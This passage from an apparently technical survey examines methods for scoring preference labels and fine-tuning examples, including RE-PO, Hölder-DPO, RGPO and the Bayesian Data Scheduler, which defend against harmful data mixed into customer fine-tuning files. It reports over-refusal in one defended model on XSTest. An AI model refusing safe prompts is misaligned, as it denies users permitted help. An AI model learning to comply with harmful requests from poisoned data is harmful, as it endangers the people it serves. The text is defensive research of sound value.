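Suppose 20 percent of the labels are wrong and the model has memorised the file, so it gives every recorded preference a probability of 0.99. Starting from η = 0.9, every label gets a trust score of 0.999, including the wrong ones. The next η is 0.999 and the next scores are 0.99999, so the method would estimate that almost all the labels are correct.

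More rounds of EM would not help. EM maximises the likelihood of the data, which reaches its highest possible value, 1, when p = 1 for every recorded label and η = 1. A model flexible enough to memorise the data therefore fits best when every label is treated as correct, including the wrong ones.

Stopping training early probably protects RE-PO from memorising wrong labels in practice. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks learn general patterns first and overfit wrong labels later, which is why they fit their flipping model during a warm-up stage. The noise-injection test also suggests that memorisation had not become dominant in that experiment. A trainer who wanted more protection could score each pair with a model trained on the rest of the data. That would stop the model from memorising the label it is judging, but would not catch a mistake that annotators repeat across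 many pairs.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge a different danger, that a badly misaligned starting model could give high scores to wrong labels. They started from models that already behaved well and saw no such failure.

The size of the reward gaps also causes problems. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) point out in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that the gaps grow as training sharpens the model, so a fixed cut-off flags more and more labels. In RE-PO, doubling every gap lowers a p of 0.2 to 0.06. With η = 0.9, the trust score then falls from 0.69 to 0.36, even though there is no new evidence about the pair. Luo and colleagues avoid this by dividing the gaps by a robust estimate of their spread before judging any label.

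They also prove a limit on how accurately any method can detect flipped labels. Suppose the true preference probabilities are known, and each label is equally likely to be faithful or flipped. If the favoured response has a probability of 0.8, even the best possible test misjudges the label 20 percent of the time. To find every flipped label in a dataset of n pairs, the reward gaps have to be about as large as log n. For 10,000 pairs, that means a gap of about 9.2, or a preference probability of 0.9999. Human preferences are rarely that one-sided, so many trust scores should be middling even when the method works correctly.

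### A loss that ignores extreme labels

In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) introduce Hölder-DPO, a loss designed to be redescending, which means that a label's influence approaches zero as the model's disagreement with it becomes extreme. They prove that DPO and four of its variants lack this property. In Hölder-DPO, a flipped pair's influence is its influence in DPO multiplied by p^γ, where γ is a constant that the trainer chooses.

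Although RE-PO came from a mixture likelihood, its pull fades in a similar way. The last two columns below use η = 0.9 and γ = 2:

| Probability p of the recorded preference | DPO | RE-PO | Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.0004 |

The columns have different overall scales, so the useful comparison is how each one changes from row to row. DPO gives the most weight to the labels that the model finds least likely. RE-PO gives the most weight to moderately surprising labels, and Hölder-DPO gives little weight to a label once p has fallen to 0.2.

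After training, Hölder-DPO estimates ε, the share of flipped labels, and flags that share of the pairs, starting with the lowest p. It estimates ε by letting the clean model account for only a fraction ξ of the data. If flipped labels contribute almost nothing to the loss, the best-fitting ξ is about 1 − ε. This requires flipped labels to be very improbable under the true preference model, much as irreducibility requires observations that only one source produces. Pairs with close preferences don't meet this requirement, since a flipped label still has a probability of 0.4 when the true preference is 60 to 40.

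Fujisawa and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 pairs of generated film reviews, ranked by how positive they were. They flipped 40 percent of the labels:

| γ | Estimated ε (true value 0.4) | Share of flagged labels that were flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

At γ = 2, the setting used in all their other experiments, nearly all the flagged labels had in fact been flipped. But the method flagged only 24 percent of the pairs, so it caught about 55 percent of the flips, and 24 percent of the remaining pairs still had flipped labels. At γ = 6 it caught 86 percent of the flips. A trainer who doesn't know ε has no obvious way to choose between these settings, so γ plays much the same role as a prior on ε. The film reviews were also an easy test, because the experimenters had removed pairs whose two responses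 were nearly equal.

Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25 percent of the labels were wrong in Anthropic's HH dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, to which no noise had been added. Earlier studies reported similar figures. Removing the flagged pairs improved every training method tested, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data. In many of the removed pairs, the request was one that a model should refuse, but both responses supplied the information. The annotators then had no safe answer to prefer, so it is not clear that their labels were mistakes in the usual sense.

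Hölder-DPO's p leaves out the prior, so it is not a trust score. Combining p with the estimated ε by Bayes' rule would produce one, but the method only ranks labels by p and removes the lowest-ranked ones. Its results against other methods differ between research groups. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, Hölder-DPO scored 30.1 on Mistral and 39.3 on Llama, below RE-PO on both and below ordinary DPO on Llama. In experiments by Fujisawa and colleagues, with 40 percent of the labels flipped, it beat DPO by about five points on two larger models.

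### Confusion matrices in 2026

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong et al., 2026) returned to the 1979 design. Its method, RGPO, fits a confusion matrix for each annotator, with three possible labels (A, B or tie), before any language model is trained. The language model has no part in the scoring, so it cannot raise the scores by memorising labels. However, RGPO needs several labels for each pair, which few public datasets provide.

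For each pair, RGPO computes the probability of each possible true label and keeps the most probable one, dropping the pair if there is a tie. It weights each remaining pair by how much the annotators agreed, with reliable annotators counting for more. Under the published formula and default setting, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an even split gets 0.5. These weights are not trust scores, and their range is surprisingly narrow for a method meant to suppress contested pairs.

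On MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO from 35.6 to 38.3. Using only the inferred labels gave 37.5 and using only the weights gave 35.8, so most of the benefit came from the confusion matrices. Deleting the labels that annotators had marked as unsure gave 36.1. The largest gain on MultiPref was with SimPO on Qwen2.5 7B, from 73.1 to 80.1. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, Qwen trained with DPO fell from 78.2 to 77.1.

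The gains on a second dataset, HelpSteer2, are harder to explain by annotator reliability. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the record as a stand-in. "Annotator 3" is whoever gave the label in position 3, and may be many different people, although scores did differ by position in how generous and decisive they were. With SimPO on Llama, the win rate rose from 28.6 to 40.3, a bigger gain than any on MultiPref, which does identify its annotators.

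RGPO also estimated the reliability of the 227 MultiPref annotators. The average was 0.65, and most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8, whereas RE-PO scored most of them close to 1. The two scores measure different things, since RGPO averages accuracy over three possible labels, so random guessing would score 0.33, and it compares each annotator with the other annotators rather than with a model in training.

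Both methods found a tail of very low reliabilities. Cao and colleagues attribute it to noisy annotators. Huang and colleagues investigated and concluded that these annotators had mostly labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. MultiPref has an average of 184 labels per annotator, which is plenty to estimate the six free parameters of a confusion matrix, but the average doesn't show how few labels some annotators gave. Huang and colleagues' explanation seems safer for RGPO's tail. It may not apply to RE-PO, where an annotator with few labels would tend to stay near the prior.

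### Error or disagreement

All of these methods assume that there is a true preference, which an annotator can get wrong, but two people can want different things from an assistant without either being mistaken. In *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) caution that subjective labels, such as judgements of art, may have no objective truth.

The Bradley-Terry model allows for some disagreement. At p = 0.8, it predicts that one careful label in five will favor the other option, which is why a label with p = 0.2 from an annotator with η = 0.99 still has a trust score of 0.96. But the model treats these disagreements as independent and random, while someone with different values will disagree in the same direction every time.

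Suppose 80 percent of annotators always prefer cautious answers, 20 percent always prefer direct ones, and nobody makes mistakes. A model trained on everyone's labels gives the cautious answer a probability of 0.8 in each pair, so every label from a minority annotator has p = 0.2. Starting from η = 0.9, complete updates reduce that annotator's reliability to 0.69, 0.36, 0.12 and then 0.03. Once η falls below 0.5, RE-PO reverses the annotator's labels and counts them as preferences for caution. The model's probability for the cautious answer then climbs from 0.8 towards 1, even though a fifth of annotators prefer direct answers.

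This is an extreme case, since real annotators agree about many pairs. Someone who differed from the majority on a few topics would keep a high η and much of their influence on those topics. The method most disadvantages people whose values affect nearly every judgement they make.

Huang and colleagues reply that their hidden preference is a statistical summary of diverse opinions and does not force a single correct answer. That is a fair defence of the summary, but it redefines a reliable annotator as one who agrees with the aggregate of the annotators' opinions. Their method treats contested pairs more gently than RE-PO does because it can label them ties. The share of ties on MultiPref was 29 percent under their method, compared with 12 percent under simple averaging. In one evenly split pair, the prompt asked for good ways to keep food warm, and both answers were reasonable lists. Giving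 such pairs little weight loses almost nothing, but an even split over a moral question would also get little weight.

A more practical reply is that correcting labels improves training. *RLTHF* (2025) describes flipping every label that a reward model contradicted, which was 25 percent of the HH dataset and 20 percent of a dataset of summaries. On both datasets, DPO improved the model more with the flipped labels than with the originals, and the paper concludes that flipping corrected more errors than it introduced. This is good evidence that many of the contradicted labels were worse for training, but weaker evidence that they were errors, because a judge who shares the majority's preferences would also favor a model that had lost the minority's.

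Results from Luo and colleagues give another reason not to infer too much from win rates. They used their own method to fine-tune a language model on preference data with 10 to 30 percent of the labels flipped, and it had a higher win rate than a model trained by ordinary DPO on the clean labels. Undoing every flip would only have restored the clean labels, so part of the gain must have come from something other than finding the flips.

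Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse both random flips and close calls, where labels vary because the responses are nearly equal. Both kinds of noise affect what the model learns in almost the same way. If the preferences are clearly separated and the dataset is large, the error on new pairs stays near zero until the noise rate approaches one half. The distinction may therefore not matter much to a trainer who only wants the majority's preference, but it matters a great deal for a trust score, because a close call contains no error to find.

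One label per pair cannot show whether annotators disagree because of a slip of attention or a difference in values. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that when annotators differ and give only pairwise choices, the distribution of their preferences is not identifiable, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Asking the same annotator about the same pair a few weeks later would also help, because someone who made a slip will often answer differently the second time, while someone with different values should give the same answer again.

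## Trust scores for fine-tuning examples

A preference label has only one alternative, so a model of correct labels also describes flipped ones. A fine-tuning example, a prompt with a single response, has no such counterpart, so computing a trust score for it requires a separate description of contaminating examples. Most methods use the training loss instead, on the assumption that bad examples are harder for a model to fit.

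### Raising each likelihood to a power

An early method for inferring a weight for every example comes from Wang, Kucukelbir and Blei (2016), in *Robust Probabilistic Modeling with Bayesian Data Reweighting*. They take an ordinary probabilistic model, raise the likelihood of each observation to a power wᵢ, and treat wᵢ as one more unknown with its own prior. On the log scale, the quantity to maximise becomes

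log p(θ) + log p(w) + w₁ log f(y₁) + … + wₙ log f(yₙ)

Shrinking the weight of a very improbable observation raises the total by more than the prior lowers it. With one of the priors they analyse, a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 1, the most probable weight is 1/(1 + loss), where the loss is −log f(y). A loss of 1 gives a weight of 0.5, and a loss of 9 gives 0.1.

Raising a normal density to the power w produces a bell curve with variance σ²/w, so the weight has the same effect as the hidden Wᵢ in the Student t model. Like Wᵢ, it is not a trust score, but it can protect an estimate from outliers. Wang and colleagues simulated network delays with a rate of 5, except during failures, when the rate was 50. With failures 25 percent of the time, the ordinary model's estimate of the rate was about 18, and reweighting moved it towards 5.

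### Why a high loss suggests a wrong label

Most of the evidence that losses can separate good labels from bad comes from image classifiers. A network learns correct labels early because they usually fit patterns that many examples share, but it has to memorise random labels, which takes longer. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, show this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 50 percent label noise, accuracy under ordinary training peaked at 84.8 percent, then fell to 55.9 percent as the network memorised wrong labels. With 80 percent noise, it fell from 67.8 to 25.3 percent. Losses therefore separate good labels from bad much better early in training than later.

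After each pass through the data, Arazo and colleagues rescale each example's loss to between 0 and 1 and fit a mixture of two beta distributions to the losses using EM. They then use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that an example belongs to the high-loss group. The higher this probability, the more the training relies on the network's own prediction rather than the recorded label.

This is the two-source model from the earlier sections with a loss in place of the observation, and its output is a real probability. That probability is a trust score only if the low-loss group coincides with the clean source. Difficult examples with correct labels also have high losses, and Arazo and colleagues acknowledge that they are easy to confuse with mislabeled examples.

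Systematic errors, such as deer consistently labelled as horses, are a bigger problem. In *DivideMix*, Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) found that the network learned these errors quickly because they form a pattern, and most losses were close to zero before the mixture could separate clean labels from wrong ones. They therefore penalised confident predictions early in training. They also replaced the beta distributions with normal ones, which separated the groups better, and trained two networks that score each other's data, so that neither reinforces its own mistakes. If a label's probability of being clean is below 0.5, *DivideMix* discards the label but keeps the image. *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021) applied the beta mixture to text.

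Harmful fine-tuning examples are more like the deer and horses than like random labels. They all train a model to comply with requests it should refuse. That pattern is simple, so their losses could fall quickly too. A method that relies on loss needs a way to keep those losses high.

### Adding a trusted reference set

*A Bayesian Approach to Data Point Selection* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) infers a weight for each example in a large uncurated file, using a small trusted set from the task the trainer cares about. The method treats the model's parameters as dependent on the weighted examples, and the trusted set as dependent on the parameters. An example gains weight relative to the others if a model that does well on the trusted set also gives it a low loss.

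Xu and colleagues added a prior that pulls the average weight towards a value the trainer chooses, because most of the weights fell towards zero in their first experiments. In one test, the training data held 4,975 images of the digit nine and 25 of the digit four, all from a standard labelled dataset, and they chose an average of 0.005. In another, they chose 0.8 for a photograph dataset in which half the labels were noisy. The weights measure how useful an example is for the target task. If they were trust scores, the averages would be close to 1 in the first test and about 0.5 in the second.

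On image data with 80 percent label noise, the method's accuracy was about 20 points higher than that of methods that did not select data. The gains were much smaller for a language model with 3 billion parameters. Its accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam where guessing would get 25 percent, rose from 25.2 to 26.6 percent.

### The Bayesian Data Scheduler

Hu and colleagues adapted this approach to harmful fine-tuning. Their trusted reference set pairs harmful requests with safe answers. The set is not a sample from f, since a customer's film reviews, for example, look nothing like refusals. Their method, the Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS), compares the texts through the model rather than directly.

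In the graphical model, every customer example xᵢ has an unknown number wᵢ, which Hu and colleagues call its safety attribute. The examples and these numbers together shape the fine-tuned model's parameters θ, and θ determines how probable the safe answers in the reference set are. The reference set can therefore affect wᵢ only through θ.

A transformation turns wᵢ, which can be any number, into a data weight sᵢ. As in Wang and colleagues' method, sᵢ is a power on the example's likelihood. Up to a constant, the log of the posterior is

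log prior − (loss on the safe examples) − Σ sᵢ [L(θ, xᵢ) − L(θ̂, xᵢ)]

Here θ̂ is a second model, fitted only to the weighted customer file. The probability of θ given the weights has a normalising constant that depends on the weights, and Hu and colleagues approximate that constant with this single best-fitting model.

The difference in square brackets is between an example's loss under θ, which has also trained on refusals, and its loss under θ̂, which has not. A harmful example might have losses of 2.5 and 0.3, and the gap of 2.2 would lower its weight. An ordinary film review might have losses of 0.5 and 0.3, so its weight would hardly change. A review that is difficult for both models would also keep its weight, because the difficulty cancels out.

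The working algorithm, however, drops θ̂. Hu and colleagues set the loss of θ̂ to zero, reasoning that θ̂ fits the customer's file well. This is reasonable for examples with substantial weight. But θ̂ fits the *weighted* file, so it barely trains on examples with near-zero weight and may fit them poorly. The approximation is worst for examples the method has already rejected, and it removes the protection for difficult but harmless ones. The resulting weight update is essentially the same as the one Xu and colleagues used.

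Each training step then has three parts:

1. Draw a small batch of safe examples and a small batch of customer examples.
2. Adjust θ to reduce the loss on the safe batch plus the weighted loss on the customer batch.
3. Adjust the numbers wᵢ, lowering those whose examples have high losses.

Steps 2 and 3 use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which moves the unknowns up the gradient of the log posterior and adds random noise. With suitable step sizes and enough steps, the noise makes the current values approximately a draw from the posterior. BDS uses the last draw as the finished model.

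### Why the transformation matters

Without θ̂, the update is flawed because it only lowers weights, even those of harmless examples. If sᵢ is wᵢ (the identity transformation), each example's weight falls at a rate equal to its loss. The weights of harmful examples fall faster, but any weight can become negative. The sigmoid transformation keeps each weight between 0 and 1 but doesn't stop it from falling.

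Hu and colleagues solved this with the softmax transformation, sᵢ = exp(wᵢ)/Σ exp(wⱼ), which makes the weights sum to 1 over the file. The loss now pushes wᵢ up or down in proportion to

sᵢ × (weighted average loss of the file − L(θ, xᵢ))

If all examples start with equal weights, and 900 clean ones each have a loss of 0.5 while 100 harmful ones each have a loss of 2.5, the average loss is 0.7. Each clean example is 0.2 below the average and gains weight, while each harmful one is 1.8 above it and loses weight nine times as fast as a clean one gains it.

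The choice of transformation made a large difference in a test with 10 percent harmful data:

| Transformation | Harmful score | Accuracy on the customer's task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.2 | 93.7 |
| Sigmoid | 16.7 | 92.2 |
| Identity | 16.5 | 0.0 |

Llama 2 scores 0 on this task even before fine-tuning, because it doesn't answer in the required format. It also scores 0 after fine-tuning under the identity transformation, so it apparently learned nothing from the customer's file.

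### Results against other defences

The main experiments used the setup from the first section, with Llama 2 7B, 1,000 customer examples and film reviews as the customer's task. BDS also trained on 1,000 safe examples. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning and with Booster, a defence that simulates harmful fine-tuning in advance and trains the model to resist it:

| Harmful share of the file | Ordinary fine-tuning | Booster | BDS |
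|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.9 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 25.5 | 1.3 |
| 50% | not reported | 77.2 | 1.2 |
| 90% | not reported | 75.9 | 1.5 |

Each harmful score comes from 1,000 outputs, so a score near 1.2 has a standard error of about 0.3. The differences within the BDS column therefore mean little. Accuracy on the film reviews stayed between 92 and 94 percent.

The result held across the other settings Hu and colleagues tried. At 10 percent harmful data, BDS scored 1.3 on Gemma 2 9B and 0.9 on Qwen2 7B. With only 100 safe examples, BDS scored 1.7 and Booster scored 62.2. With a customer file of 10,000 examples, 30 percent of them harmful, BDS scored 1.3 and Booster scored 77.2.

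In most of these experiments, the safe examples, harmful examples and test prompts all came from versions of one dataset, BeaverTails, which makes the task easier. Hu and colleagues addressed this by taking the harmful examples from two other collections, and BDS still scored between 0.8 and 1.9. Training with BDS took 2.04 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 2.01 for ordinary fine-tuning.

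These scores depend on one moderation model's harm ratings. Akram and colleagues found that different measures can favour different defences. After an attack, their own method produced the safest content as scored by OpenAI's moderation model but refused only 20 percent of harmful prompts, while a version of Booster refused 50 percent.

Hu and colleagues also tested BDS on XSTest, which includes safe prompts that sound dangerous. The model fully refused 21.2 percent of the safe prompts and complied with 11.0 percent of the unsafe ones, although some of that compliance was harmless, such as an answer that rejected a racist premise. Hu and colleagues attribute the needless refusals to the base model's limited understanding, but training on 1,000 refusals may also have contributed. They give no figures for a model trained without BDS.

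### How much the weights contribute

BDS does two things at once. It trains on safe examples throughout fine-tuning, and it weights the customer's examples. Several experiments help to separate the two:

| Method | Harmful score, 10% harmful | Accuracy (%) | Harmful score, 30% harmful | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDS | 1.2 | 93.7 | 1.2 | 93.3 |
| Safe examples without weights | not reported | not reported | 11.2 | 93.7 |
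| Weights without safe examples | 77.9 | 94.3 | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| Language model as judge | 35.2 | 90.0 | 40.5 | 89.7 |
| SAFT | 27.6 | 91.3 | 29.6 | 90.9 |

The second row shows that mixing in safe examples alone accounts for much of the protection. With 30 percent harmful data, it gave a harmful score of 11.2, compared with 40.6 for Booster. Ordinary fine-tuning had already reached 61.7 with 20 percent harmful data. Adding the weights reduced the score from 11.2 to 1.2, a large relative improvement and good evidence that they pick out harmful examples.

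The 77.9 in the third row is harder to interpret. It is far worse than the 33.7 for ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no weights, but the ordinary model had been through a separate round of safety training on the reference set. BDS apparently uses that set only during fine-tuning, so removing it would take away the model's safety training as well as the information for scoring examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the reference set helps with scoring alone.

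The last two rows are filters, which remove examples. One uses a language model to judge whether each example is harmful to use for fine-tuning, and the other, SAFT, looks for harmful examples in the model's activations. The language-model judge did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and both filters lowered accuracy because they also discarded good examples. Hu and colleagues take this as support for soft weights over hard decisions. They may be right, but mixing in safe examples without any scoring also beat both filters at 30 percent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of soft weights.

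A fifth method, DSIR, resamples the customer's file to make it resemble the reference set. It scored 56.1 with 10 percent harmful data in the file, considerably worse than using no defence. A likely reason is that the reference set is full of harmful requests, so the examples that most resemble it are the harmful ones.

### Scoring new files with a neural scheduler

The version described so far learns a separate number for every example, so training has to start again with each new file. Hu and colleagues also trained a small language model with 125 million parameters to read an example and output its wᵢ. Training updates this model's parameters instead of the individual numbers.

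On the film reviews, the network gave a harmful score of 1.7, close to the 1.2 of the original version. The same network, without retraining, then weighted new film reviews and a file of news articles, which gave scores of 2.5 and 2.8. This is useful for a provider with many customers. However, the default harmful examples all came from BeaverTails, so the network may partly have learned to recognise that dataset.

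The network outputs a single number, wᵢ, for each example, with no measure of uncertainty. This output doesn't distinguish between two examples with the same wᵢ, even if one belongs to a familiar type and the other is unlike anything in the training data.

### A flat prior works and five Gaussian priors fail

BDS normally uses a flat prior, which treats every value of wᵢ as equally plausible. Hu and colleagues compared it with five Gaussian priors at 10 percent harmful data:

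| Prior on each wᵢ | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| Flat | 1.2 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 20.4 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 21.2 |
| Mean 0.1, standard deviation 0.1 | 20.2 |
| Mean 0.1, standard deviation 1 | 21.8 |
| Mean 0.1, standard deviation 10 | 20.1 |

They suggest that a Gaussian prior imposes constraints that may be wrong, since a provider doesn't know how much of the file is harmful. But a prior with a standard deviation of 10 hardly seems constraining and would probably behave almost like a flat one.

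The softmax formula may explain this. In a file of 1,000 examples, each weight starts at 0.001, and the push from the loss on wᵢ is multiplied by that weight. For the harmful examples above, whose losses are 1.8 above average, the push is only 0.0018. A Gaussian prior with standard deviation 10 pulls back with a force of 0.01 for every unit that wᵢ moves. The two balance once wᵢ has moved by 0.18, which leaves a harmful example with about 82 percent of the weight of a clean one. Narrower priors keep the weights even closer together. A flat prior never pulls back, so the weights can keep separating as long as training continues.

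This explanation is incomplete. Apart from their overall scale, nearly equal weights should work about as well as no weights, yet the unweighted version scored 11.2 with three times as much harmful data. The protection depends heavily on the prior, and the prior that works leaves the weights unconstrained.

### Whether the weights are probabilities

Given f, g and ε, a trust score depends only on the example itself, while a softmax weight also depends on the other examples in the file. If a customer uploads every example twice, each weight halves, although no example has become less trustworthy. The average weight depends only on the size of the file, so it is the same for 1,000 clean examples as for 1,000 harmful ones. Hu and colleagues multiply the weights by a constant in some plots to make them easier to read, but the average still doesn't depend on whether the examples are harmful.

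The weights therefore cannot show that a whole file is bad. BDS did score 1.8 on an entirely harmful file, but Hu and colleagues used 5,000 safe examples for that test instead of 1,000. Because the weights must sum to 1, they can only shift influence among the harmful examples, so the protection must have come mainly from the safe examples.

Adding the same constant to every wᵢ also leaves the softmax weights unchanged, which makes one of the robustness tests uninformative. Hu and colleagues started all the wᵢ at the same value, varied that value from 0.001 to 10 across runs, and found harmful scores between 1.1 and 1.5. But all of these starting values give every example equal weight. For the same reason, Gaussian priors with means of 0 and 0.1 are equivalent, so the small differences between them in the table are variation between runs.

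More seriously, the constant makes the posterior improper under the flat prior. The posterior density does not change when the same amount is added to every wᵢ, so it integrates to infinity. Fixing one of the wᵢ at zero would remove the shared constant, but the posterior would still be improper. With θ fixed, the weighted average loss cannot exceed the largest loss in the file, so the density never falls below some positive value, and the remaining wᵢ still range over an infinite space.

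This contradicts the paper's convergence theorem, which guarantees that the sampler approaches the posterior. The theorem assumes that the posterior pulls the unknowns back more strongly the farther they move from zero. (The published inequality has the wrong sign for this, but the intention is clear.) If all the wᵢ increase together, the softmax gradients along that direction sum to zero and nothing pulls the wᵢ back, so the assumption fails and there is no posterior for the sampler to approach.

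The Dirichlet distribution, which Wang and colleagues had already used, is a proper prior on weights with a fixed sum. Suppose the prior is uniform and the losses are fixed at 0.5 for 900 clean examples and 2.5 for 100 harmful ones. If the weights sum to 1, as in BDS, genuine Bayesian inference would separate the examples only slightly, giving harmful ones an average posterior weight about 0.2 percent below that of clean ones. If the weights sum to 1,000, as they would in Wang and colleagues' approach, the separation would be moderate, with average posterior weights of about 1.07 for clean examples and 0.34 for harmful ones.

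The practical algorithm may not be sampling. With the reported learning rate of 0.005 and 2,000 steps, the noise in the published update would randomly shift each wᵢ, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, while the loss would shift the weight of a typical harmful example by about 0.01. Yet the published weights separate clean and harmful examples well, so the program must differ from the equations, perhaps by enlarging the gradients and reducing the noise. Hu and colleagues report fine-tuning with a version of Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients in a way the convergence theorem doesn't cover.

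None of this undermines the harmful scores, which Hu and colleagues measured directly. But it does mean the weights are better understood as the result of an optimisation that favours low-loss examples, and that the term "posterior" describes the method's origin.

The discarded comparison with θ̂ might have been a better basis for a trust score. If the losses are total negative log-likelihoods, the gap L(θ, xᵢ) − L(θ̂, xᵢ) is the log of a likelihood ratio in which the model fitted to the customer's file replaces g. With ε = 0.05, the gaps of 2.2 and 0.2 in the earlier example would give contamination probabilities of 0.32 and 0.06. This is imperfect because θ̂ is also fitted to the clean examples, but the score would not depend on a softmax, and a trainer could correct it for a different ε.

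### Later methods

*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that comes close to this likelihood ratio. It deals with files in which harmful material sits inside otherwise ordinary examples. With a single score per example, the trainer has to keep or discard both parts together, so the method scores each token (a word or piece of a word). It does this using two fixed reference models, one well aligned and one deliberately fine-tuned on toxic data.

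Let a be the probability that the aligned model gives to a token, and b the probability that the misaligned one gives to it. The method computes a/(a + b). By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that the token came from the aligned model if both were equally likely beforehand, so it is a trust score with ε = 0.5. An and colleagues then use it to control training. For small values of one setting, their formula reduces to doubling the score and capping it at 1:

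| Likelihood ratio b/a | Trust score with ε = 0.5 | Approximate data weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The doubling lets a neutral token keep its full influence, which matters because the two models agree about most ordinary text. As a probability, a/(a + b) would be far too pessimistic for a mostly clean file. With ε = 0.05, a likelihood ratio of 19 gives a trust score of 0.50 instead of 0.05. Still, the score compares two identifiable sources, unlike a softmax weight. However, the provider needs toxic data to build the misaligned model, which BDS does not require.

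*Antibody* also needs harmful data in advance. Before fine-tuning, it trains the model so that harmful examples produce only small gradients, which slows learning from them. During fine-tuning, it weights the examples in each batch using what the aligned model has learned about safety.

Both approaches need a detectable difference between harmful and ordinary examples. There is less difference to detect when ordinary data does the damage. For example, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that fine-tuning on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, made three models substantially more harmful. Hu and colleagues tested BDS on a completely clean file, but there was almost no damage to prevent, since ordinary fine-tuning scored only 1.3, compared with 1.1 for BDS.

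*CANARY* (2026) examines the fine-tuned model's hidden states for signs of contamination. In its tests, harmful medical advice left a detectable trace, while a harmless change of persona and random tokens did not. A provider could use such a test to decide whether a file needs closer inspection, but would need another method to find the bad examples because the test does not score them individually.

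Researchers also use Bayesian methods to select data for quality, but usually not to estimate how trustworthy each example is. *Learning Multi-Indicator Weights for Data Selection* (2026) rates each example on several indicators and keeps the examples with the highest weighted totals. It chooses the weights with Bayesian optimisation, a search method. The uncertainty in that search is about which weights will work well, so an example's total is a ranking score with no probability attached. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) weights whole domains of training data, so it cannot distinguish a good example from a bad one in the same domain.

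*DataFlex* (2026), a general framework for data selection, domain mixing and example weighting, notes that a trainer who selects examples beforehand can skip the rejected ones, while a trainer who weights them during training must first compute the loss for every example. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, adds that weights give finer control than selection but can destabilise training if they are "poorly calibrated", meaning badly chosen rather than statistically miscalibrated.

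## Whether the scores are calibrated

There is a general argument that contamination probabilities computed with Bayes' rule must be calibrated. It has three premises:

1. The model family contains the truth, so some setting of its parameters describes how the two sources really produce data.
2. The prior matches the population of datasets, so ε, f and g really vary from file to file in the way the prior describes.
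3. The computation is exact.

If all three hold, the scores are calibrated on average over the population. Suppose we collect all the examples, across all files, that were assigned a contamination probability of 0.3. Given everything in its file, each has a 30 percent chance of being contaminated, so in the long run 30 percent of them are.

### Dawid's theorem

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns the next day whether it rained. Dawid proved that if a rule selects infinitely many days using only what the forecaster knew in advance, the difference between the share of rainy days and the average forecast on those days goes to zero, with probability one according to the forecaster's own beliefs. The rule can select days with a forecast near 0.3, which gives ordinary calibration, or days that follow a rainy day,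 so the theorem also covers calibration within subgroups.

The words "according to the forecaster's own beliefs" make the result much weaker. They mean that a coherent Bayesian expects to be calibrated whatever the weather turns out to be. Dawid saw this as a problem for Bayesian theory, because such a forecaster has to discount any evidence of miscalibration, however strong.

Dawid also explained that the forecasts really are calibrated in the long run if the model family includes the true distribution, the data eventually determine the parameters, and the prior excludes none of their possible values. The prior then doesn't have to match any population, because the data outweigh it. The condition on the model family is essential, since Oakes (1985) proved that no prior gives calibrated forecasts for every possible sequence of events.

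Unlike the weather forecaster, a trainer scores all the examples in a file at once and usually never learns which were contaminated. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) concludes that, without such feedback and for events whose order carries no information, a Bayesian should expect to be calibrated only if the events are independent. Contamination indicators are independent if ε is known, but not if it is unknown, because each contaminated example then makes others more likely. The data may never determine ε (see the section on identifiability).

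### Calibrated on average, wrong for every file

Suppose half of a provider's customers upload files with ε = 0.01 and half upload files with ε = 0.09. The provider uses the average, 0.05, for everyone, and scores examples by the eager phrase, which opens 38 percent of contaminating responses and 2 percent of clean ones. Every example with the phrase gets a contamination probability of 0.50. In files of 1,000 examples, the expected counts are:

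| File | Contaminants with the phrase | Clean examples with the phrase | Share contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 3.8 | 19.8 | 0.16 |
| ε = 0.09 | 34.2 | 18.2 | 0.65 |
| Both together | 38.0 | 38.0 | 0.50 |

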